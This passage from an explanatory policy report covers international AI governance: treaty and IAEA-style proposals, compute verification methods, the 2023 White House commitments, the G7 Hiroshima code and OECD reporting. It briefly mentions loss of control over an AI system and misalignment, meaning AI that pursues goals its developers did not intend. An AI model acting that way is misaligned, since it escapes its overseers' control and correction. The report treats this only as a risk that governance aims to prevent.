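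The third argument is about timing. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) warned that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than having many separate ones. If governments had written the American threshold of 10^26 operations into a treaty in 2023, better algorithms would gradually have made it too high. Lowering it might have required every member's consent, whereas the Commerce Department could have changed the American threshold by itself.

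Treaty drafters can reduce this problem by putting technical details in an annex that members can update without a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits this way on substances it already covers. An annex helps when numbers go out of date, but it helps less if the basic idea turns out to be wrong, for example if training compute stops being a useful guide to what a model can do.

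### Institutions proposed in 2023

On 22 May 2023, Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The proposed agency would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. It would leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to individual countries.

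António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only the UN's member states could create one. Neither he nor OpenAI's leaders explained how to get rival governments to accept inspectors.

Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, split the work among four possible bodies.

| Body | What it would do | Existing body like it | Main difficulty |
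|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about the risks and uses of advanced AI | The UN's climate science panel | Keeping politics out of its findings |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards for the most advanced models, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency; the IAEA | Persuading states to join |
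| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Sharing the benefits without spreading dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to leading models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

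The commission would require the least of governments, because its scientific reports would not be binding. The governance organisation would come closest to solving the problem in the two-country example, but only if it monitored compliance and members penalised violations. The collaborative could give countries without an AI industry something in return for accepting rules, and so a reason to take part.

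Trager and colleagues worked out one way to impose penalties in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. The organisation examines whether each country's regulator applies them in practice.
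3. Members ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI went into making them.
4. Members also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. A country has to enforce these bans itself to keep its own certificate.

Governments already use parts of this model. The UN's aviation agency audits national aviation regulators. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, lists countries with poor controls, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. An advantage for AI is that international officials would mostly examine regulators, so fewer foreigners would need access to a company's secrets.

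The trade bans correspond to the penalty F in the example. They hurt only if the certified group accounts for enough trade, so the plan needs several large economies from the start. They would also be expensive for the members, particularly if China stayed outside. Customs officials would have trouble telling which goods involved AI, increasingly so as more companies use it. The chip restrictions look easier to enforce than the import ban because few companies make advanced chips.

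Later proposals still combine national and international bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with domestic rules that become stricter in three phases: risk assessments before training, then better security, then usage reports and audits of data centres. It acknowledges that the international institutions may take years or decades to build. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three approaches: stopping the technology from spreading, letting states develop it under mutual checks, and giving a single international body a monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

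### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its inspectors compare what a country reports about its nuclear material with what they find on site, using measurements, seals and cameras. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept these inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

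| Question | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce physical ingredient? | Yes, highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Yes, advanced chips, but companies use them in large numbers for ordinary work |
| How much of it is dangerous? | The IAEA's benchmark is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Nobody knows, and the amount falls as algorithms improve |
| Can people copy the finished product? | No, each bomb needs new material | Yes, at almost no cost |
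| Who controls the technology? | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies |
| Can inspectors separate civilian from dangerous uses? | Often, since ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb | Rarely, since one model can do both |
| Can they do their work without learning secrets? | Largely, by measuring material | Only with tools that are still in development, if they need to examine models or code |

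The nuclear comparison works best for chips, the physical ingredient of AI. Harack and colleagues say they concentrate on chips because it is easier to put verifiable controls on a physical object than on data or algorithms. The comparison works worst for copying. A thief who steals 25 kg of uranium can make about one bomb, but one who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as there are computers to run them. An AI agency would therefore have to care about security from the first day of training.

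The table leaves out a political difference that may matter more than those it lists. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA mainly inspects countries that do not have any. An AI agency would need to inspect the countries leading in AI, above all the United States and China. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for them, since each side wanted to check on an equal.

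*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes one of those negotiations, over a complete ban on nuclear tests. By early 1963 the remaining dispute was over the number of on-site inspections each year. The United States wanted about seven, the Soviet Union offered three, and they never agreed. The treaty they signed that summer banned only the tests each side could detect without inspectors on the other's territory, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests were allowed to continue.

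The nuclear precedents also took a long time. Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, four years before it opened and 15 years before the NPT. Its members did not approve a model agreement giving inspectors much wider access to undeclared sites until 1997, after the discovery of a secret programme in Iraq. An AI agency proposed in 2023 that developed at this speed would open around 2027 and get comparable powers in the 2060s.

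Some people still find the comparison useful. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Just Security, says an international agreement is now in every country's rational interest, as happened with nuclear risks. In the two-country example, signing is in both countries' interest because it takes them from 0 points to 3, but complying is in their interest only if someone checks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has taken the comparison furthest by drafting a treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft sets thresholds above which members would monitor large training runs and others above which they would prohibit them. It would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence, whereas OpenAI's leaders wanted an agency to oversee such research.

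### What inspectors would need to check

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. For AI, this could include how much computing power a developer used, which safety tests it ran and what the results were. The advisers want a system that can confirm such claims without exposing trade secrets or making the model easier to steal.

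Most proposals combine four kinds of evidence:

- **Chip records** list who owns advanced chips and where they are, and may include logs that the chips keep of their own work.
- **Data-centre inspections** let visitors count the chips and compare the site with what its owner has declared.
- **Reports of large training runs** are similar to those the executive order required, and give inspectors something to check.
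- **Shared model tests** let several governments apply the same test to the same model, as national safety institutes later did together.

These kinds of evidence support each other. A test result is useful only if the tested model is the one the company trained and released, and a training report only if the reported work accounts for how the chips were used.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) set out an early and detailed plan for checking compliance. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) The plan has three parts. First, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights of the model it is training, which inspectors can retrieve later. Second, the developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Inspectors could, for instance, repeat a short stretch of the training and check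 whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. Third, governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can build up a large unrecorded stock. The plan exempts consumer devices and aims to keep developers' models and data confidential.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 2% of the chips in a very large data centre, and inspectors examine 150 chips at random. The chance that they miss it is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The same sample works about equally well for 100,000 chips or a million, because the result depends almost entirely on the share of chips involved. A run that used 0.2% of the chips would need a sample of about 1,500 for the same confidence, so large training runs are much easier to monitor than small ones.

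Shavit's plan left several technical problems open, including how to prove that a training record is genuine. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal verification tools did not exist. They argued that governments could often make up for this by allowing more access, such as physical inspections of data centres. Verification is therefore partly a political problem, since a government willing to admit foreign inspectors needs less new technology.

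### What is feasible now and what needs years of work

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and looked at rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm two things: that the work developers declare follows the rules, and that there is no large-scale work they have not declared. The paper describes six ways of getting evidence, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

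1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that record the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things like power use, which inspectors compare with the declared work
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. ordinary intelligence work by national agencies.

Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, because they have done similar things before and need no new equipment. It is unclear how well these would work, since whistleblowers and interviews depend on what employees know and whether they will talk. Chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence, but insecure chips might need replacing, while some of the external devices could be added to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues do not expect any of the three technical methods to be reliable without substantial further research and testing.

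Harack and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement states could verify. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that algorithms would improve quickly and that the users under inspection would include armies and intelligence agencies.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
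| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

States can already verify agreements to share things, but these do little to ease the fear of falling behind. Easing that fear would require rules on what happens inside data centres, which states cannot yet verify. Harack and colleagues think such rules could become verifiable within a few years if governments put serious effort into it. Under their scheme, data centres would install special monitoring hardware, and rival states would jointly build and check a separate data centre to analyse the records. Each state would trust the analysis because it had inspected the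 machines, and only the agreed results would leave the building.

This design is meant to get round the objection, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as decisive for now, that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would be unlikely to welcome such access either. If the technology works, inspectors could learn that a model had passed a test without seeing the model. But nobody has yet tried such a system between rival states, and Baker and colleagues note that many of the parts still need to be built and tested.

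Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who wrote the MIRI draft, are more optimistic about today's technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they believe the draft would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect now, though advances in AI could weaken it and the political will does not exist. This seems to contradict the "No" in the table, but they are probably solving a different problem. Their treaty prohibits the largest training runs, while Harack and colleagues want states to keep using AI for secret work and still prove that they are following detailed rules. Checking that a large data centre is not training a model at all is simpler than checking how it is training one.

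Even perfect verification would only establish that a developer had followed a rule. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to work out whether staying below a certain amount of computation or a certain test score makes a model safe. They also warn that monitoring could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest limiting monitoring to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

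Koonin, in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, is more sceptical. He argues that the difficulty of verification, the self-interest of those involved and the benefits of AI set hard limits on any form of governance, and that some approaches are worse than useless because they ignore these limits. He separates rules on developing AI from rules on using it, and thinks that success with rules on use has given rules on development undeserved credibility. His point about self-interest is the same as the one in the two-country example. Whether self-interest is a permanent limit depends on p and F, and research on verification is an attempt to raise p.

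### Proposals from 2026

More people inside the industry now support this work. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Pacing means controlling how soon developers reach a given level of capability. To help make this possible, IFP recommends that national AI institutes work together on verification.

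Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests a modest first step in which companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among research to improve AI, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors check the reports. A company could then prove, for example, that it was using no more than an agreed share of its computing power to make its models more capable. The audits could begin in one country without a treaty. The executive order covered only individual training runs and clusters, so it would not have shown officials how companies divided their computing power overall.

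Martin and Kelly, two legal scholars, also want audits, but of how companies work as well as what they compute. In November 2026, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argued that it is possible to constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* describes three competing approaches among democracies: European regulation based on rights, the American preference for innovation, and a middle way in Japan and Canada. Auditable procedures could be useful to all three, since governments that disagree about how strict to be might still accept the same auditor's report. However, an audit of procedures can confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still miss a danger that none of the tests covered.

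*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) says that warnings from the heads of AI companies demand urgent international legal efforts. Altman briefed the UN Security Council that September. A few days later, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argued that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, would fail without a way to verify commitments, and proposed that Australia provide one. A middle-sized country without a leading AI company might be acceptable to both superpowers as an inspector, though Australia's alliance with the United States would count against it in Beijing.

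### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better proposals will be enough. In their view, the United States and China both put national advantage first, other countries care more about getting access to AI than regulating it, and regulators have far less money than AI companies. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI failures or the loss of control over an AI system, makes inaction unacceptable.

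Their main example of success is the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. They identify four conditions that made this possible:

- all the major economies suffered at the same time
- experts understood the cause
- central banks and other institutions already existed
- a few authorities had the power to act quickly.

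COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but met few of these conditions. Governments argued about where the virus came from, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, falls in between. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks as a result, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act.

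An AI disaster could easily look more like COVID-19 than the financial crisis. It might begin with one company's model and hurt one country first, and other governments could then blame that company's home country instead of accepting limits on their own developers. Experts might disagree for months about whether the model was the cause. The paper recognises that crises often fail to produce good rules, but these conditions make its hope for AI look rather fragile.

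Even if a crisis leads to an agreement, the agreement may not restrict the technology involved. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt conventions on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. Neither convention limited how reactors were built or run. An AI crisis might similarly lead to a duty to report incidents, which would be useful but would not stop an AI race.

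Not all agreements follow a disaster. Harack and colleagues say that better ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Baker and colleagues think a near miss, or clear experimental evidence of a severe threat, might be enough to persuade rival states to cooperate on AI.

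Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare in either case by drafting treaties in advance, giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and setting up direct lines between governments like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Their precedent for drafting in advance is an American-led text on cutting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. It was ready years before governments adopted the cuts in 2016 as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

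Verification takes longer to prepare than a treaty text. Governments could sign a finished draft within weeks of a disaster, but they could not design, test and install monitoring hardware in that time, and political interest might have faded before it was ready. If they had not started earlier, they would have to choose between giving inspectors very wide access and signing an agreement that nobody could check.

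## The G7 code of conduct for AI developers

The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Because the code is voluntary, no government had to trust another to enforce it, so the G7 could reach agreement without a crisis to prompt it or inspectors to check compliance. Much of the wording came from promises that seven American companies had made at the White House three months earlier.

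### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. The companies would:

1. test new models before major releases, with some help from outside experts, for dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and self-replication
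2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
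8. build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

The promises that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released. They therefore did not cover GPT-4, although millions of people were using it.

Eight more companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most were not about to build a model more powerful than GPT-4, and the White House changed the scope for them to models more powerful than each company's own best. Apple signed in July 2024.

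The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force. The Biden administration wanted an international version from the start, and said in July that it would work with allies on a "strong international code of conduct". According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials consulted all the other G7 members while developing the commitments.

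### Whether companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

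The companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30, and Apple, the latest to sign, did worst with 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

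A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The sixth commitment was the only one in which the companies agreed to publish information, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company gave public evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to attract customers.

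Vague wording made scoring harder. The two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores, and it is not obvious what would count as keeping a promise to work on "advancing privacy". The study also cannot show how the companies would have behaved without the promises. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for not setting up a system to monitor compliance, and suggest that companies should have had to report what they had done within six months.

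### From the Hiroshima summit to the code

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023 and left most of the work to their ministers. The digital and technology ministers issued a statement on 7 September, and the leaders built on it in their statement of 30 October (G7 (2023)). The leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and the more detailed code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to applying the code.

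The G7 leaders also told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year, and the ministers endorsed it on 1 December. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists the framework's four parts: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the principles, the code, and joint projects.

The code came only 101 days after the first White House promises in July, and its drafters saved time by reusing American text. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the White House document's reminder that cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include". Both texts also ask for marks that identify the model that produced a piece of content but not the user. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*,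 Inflection AI, one of the first seven signatories of the July promises, describes the code as building on them and extending them beyond the United States.

### The eleven actions

Each of the eight White House commitments has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions. The table uses the numbering from the code and from the list of commitments above.

| Subject | Action in the code | White House commitment | Main change |
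|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life | 1 | Adds nuclear risks, threats to democracy and chain reactions that could affect a whole city |
| Testing and risk | 5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks | None | New |
| Testing and risk | 8. Prioritise research on reducing risks | 7 | Adds misinformation and environmental effects |
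| Incidents and reporting | 2. Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release | 4 | Adds incidents, but makes rewards for outsiders optional |
| Incidents and reporting | 3. Publish systems' abilities, limits and suitable uses | 6 | Adds risks to human rights |
| Incidents and reporting | 4. Share information and report incidents | 2 | Adds incidents |
| Security | 6. Protect systems against physical, digital and insider threats | 3 | Adds algorithms, servers and datasets |
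| Content marking | 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5 | No longer limited to sound and images, but applies only where technically feasible |
| Standards and data | 10. Help develop and adopt international technical standards | Parts of 2 and 5 | Becomes an action of its own |
| Standards and data | 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None | New, apart from a general promise on privacy |
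| Public benefit | 9. Prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8 | Adds the UN's development goals |

The G7 wanted developers to combine their own tests with independent ones, run them in secure environments and repeat them at several stages, especially before release. Developers should also keep enough records of their data and decisions for someone to trace how they built a system. Like Biden's executive order, the code sets no pass mark. Unlike the White House commitments, it rules out systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each developer decides for itself what counts as substantial.

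Incident reporting was the most useful addition, because a model can behave well in tests and still cause harm once millions of people use it. But the G7 left out the details that would make such reports dependable. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or name an authority to receive the report. Instead, developers should share information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate".

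The security action closely follows the American text, including its call to limit access to model weights and watch for insider threats. Companies later scored worst in this area. A company that had done little about its White House promise could endorse the G7 version without doing more.

The code's provision on content marking is broader but weaker than the American promise, which covered only sound and images. The code covers AI-generated content in general and encourages labels that tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. However, it calls for marking only where technically feasible, probably because people can easily remove a watermark from text by rewording it.

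The G7 hoped the action on standards would get developers in different countries to test systems, mark content and report results in compatible ways. The action on data goes well beyond the American promises of July and covers copyright, which the companies had not mentioned then. But developers are only "encouraged" to take most of these steps.

The code also has no official list of companies that signed it, unlike the White House commitments. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse it. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but sets no compute threshold.

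### Room for different laws

One sentence in the code allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". This let every G7 member endorse the same list of actions without changing its plans at home, which ranged from the EU's statute to Britain's decision not to legislate. Without that sentence, the members would have struggled to agree. Biden would have needed an act of Congress if the code had required governments to make outside testing compulsory, and the EU could not have signed a code that ruled out compulsory testing.

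It also helped that little on the list was new. Habuka and Socol de la Osa find in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code aligns closely with policies G7 members already had.

The code's flexibility allowed countries to implement it differently. One country could require developers to hire an approved laboratory, another could accept a company's own description of its tests, and both would be implementing the first action. The code also leaves developers a good deal of discretion, with the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appearing more than a dozen times in eight pages. A company that follows the code therefore cannot assume that it has met any country's legal requirements. Interoperability, in which one set of tests or documents satisfies several regulators, would still have required governments to agree on what evidence to accept.

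### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The common starting point was the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which are non-binding and call for AI that respects human rights and is transparent, secure and accountable. The principles predate ChatGPT, and the G7 presented the code as building on them in response to newer systems.

In the code, G7 governments also promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it. They gave this job to the OECD the following year, during Italy's presidency. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) traces the request to a ministerial declaration made in Trento in March 2024. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened the finished version on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

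G7 leaders also named the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), alongside the OECD, as a partner in completing the 2023 policy framework, and they promised in the code to consult it on monitoring. GPAI was useful because its membership extended beyond rich democracies to countries such as India, which was about to host GPAI's annual meeting.

In July 2024, GPAI's members merged it with the OECD's work on AI and kept the GPAI name. The OECD now lists the code's questionnaire and GPAI's projects in the same programme of work. GPAI membership is still one way a country's companies become eligible to report. Infosys, an Indian technology company, has filed twice, although India is not in the OECD.

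### What companies report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the OECD's scheme the first international framework for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI. The scheme originally had 39 questions in seven sections, which roughly follow the actions in the code. Organisations describe their practices in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

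By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, with 25 in the first round and 35 in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported in both rounds, and Amazon reported in the first. Meta and xAI have never reported. Many of the other organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, use AI without building frontier models.

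For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. The reports were hard to compare, partly because they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a model. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it. A customer trying to learn which of two companies tested its models more thoroughly might find that their reports covered different things.

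The reports were still of some use to the organisations that wrote them. In the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an account of feedback from participants, many companies said that getting different departments to agree on terms and responsibilities was as valuable as publishing the result. The OECD's own analysis in September 2025 was positive about what companies disclosed. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* summarises the analysis as finding that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial tests and AI-based tools. But the OECD relied on companies' descriptions of their own work. Bogen and colleagues also mention a University of Tokyo study in which participants objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports, which would have made them easier to compare.

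The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, and new material on AI agents. This should make reports from similar organisations easier to compare. More than 50 organisations promised to use it, but only 31 reports were ready when the OECD published the first batch on 2 October. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had promised a report but had not filed one by mid-November.

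### Supporters beyond the G7

Japan has put most of its effort into recruiting other countries. In May 2024 it set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments that support the "spirit" of the process. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported about 50 members at the launch. A second group, for companies and international organisations, followed in February 2025.

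The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community have both grown steadily. The 2025 figures come from the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), and the March 2026 figures come from the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The most recent figures come from a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*.

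| Date | Countries and regions in the Friends Group | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 50 | Group not yet formed |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 (countries), October 2026 (partners) | 70 | 52 |

Membership in the Friends Group commits a government to very little. When the group met in Tokyo in March 2026, 34 of its 66 members attended, and they agreed on an action plan that each would carry out voluntarily. A country can join without asking any company to follow the code or file a report. This may not matter much for the many members that have no frontier developers, but the group gives them some contact with the governments of countries that do.

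### The G7 summits of 2025 and 2026

The G7 turned towards the economic benefits of AI in 2025, when Canada held the presidency. Leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" in June. In December, ministers issued the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which is about helping small businesses use AI. The Hiroshima Process continued, mostly through Japan and the OECD.

France brought safety back onto the agenda in 2026. Ministers in Paris on 29 May praised the new questionnaire and called the process an important platform. At the leaders' summit in Evian in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada supported the proposal, but it led to nothing binding. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported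 that leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners".

Digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. 春夏冬 reports that the chair's statement listed the OECD questionnaire among existing tools for dealing with the risks of frontier models, alongside technical standards bodies and the international network of government testers. Ministers also considered creating a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to a serious, fast-moving incident, but did not reach a decision. Responsibility is currently spread over four G7 groups that deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs.

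### Is a voluntary code worth having?

Critics object that a company loses nothing by ignoring the code and that nobody checks what it reports. The OECD says it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports. In the two-country example, the penalty F is zero, so the code gives a government no protection against a rival that promises to be strict and then lets its developers race ahead.

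Companies also choose which risks to write about. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the questionnaire "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which often write about misalignment, because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Even so, the gap suggests that when disclosure is voluntary, companies write more about familiar risks than about some of the risks that led governments to act in 2023.

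Defenders reply that the code was meant as an interim step. The G7 asked developers to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and a shared list of actions could make those later rules more alike. Saeri and colleagues describe how this happened with climate reporting. Companies first published emissions in their own formats, then an international task force recommended a common format in 2017, which later became part of mandatory standards. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers.

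The climate example supports the idea that voluntary reporting can make later legislation easier, but the 8% cut in emissions came after reporting became compulsory. Emissions are also much easier to compare, because everyone can measure them in tonnes. The OECD warns that filing a report does not count as compliance with any other framework. A developer that also follows the EU's code of practice, which is backed by a statute, must show its compliance with that code separately.

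The code has at least outlasted Biden's executive order. Trump revoked the order but did not withdraw the United States from the Hiroshima Process, and the leading American developers still file reports with the OECD. These reports are public, whereas the ones Biden wanted would have gone to the government. The public reports are less informative, though, because developers don't have to disclose planned training runs or the full results of safety tests.

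Some governments now want outside checks on AI developers. In November 2026, Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Hiroshima Process as part of the groundwork. It commits the signatories to safety standards overseen by national authorities, with independent evaluation by third parties, and treats better incident reporting as urgent. The declaration is non-binding, and Canada and France were the only G7 countries among the first to sign.

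## Differences between national laws and the Council of Europe treaty

Every G7 member could endorse the 2023 code because each was free to apply it in its own way. Common rules would have been much harder to agree on. The EU, Britain, the United States and China all accepted in 2023 that developers should assess the risks of their models, but they differed on which models to cover, who should check them and what companies had to disclose. The Council of Europe finished a binding treaty on AI in 2024, and its negotiators reached agreement largely by leaving those differences unresolved.

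### Four approaches to general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and classified AI systems by their use. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as high-risk. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because the same model can sort CVs, write poems and explain chemistry, so the EU's member governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on such models during negotiations.

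Britain's white paper of March 2023 set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines, to apply them within their own fields. The principles had no legal force of their own. The main gap was that no regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model before someone put it to a regulated use.

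The United States also relied on existing regulators, but its regulators had stronger powers to punish companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and it opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023. Laws of this kind mostly apply after a company has misled or harmed someone. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order was the main exception, since it applied during training.

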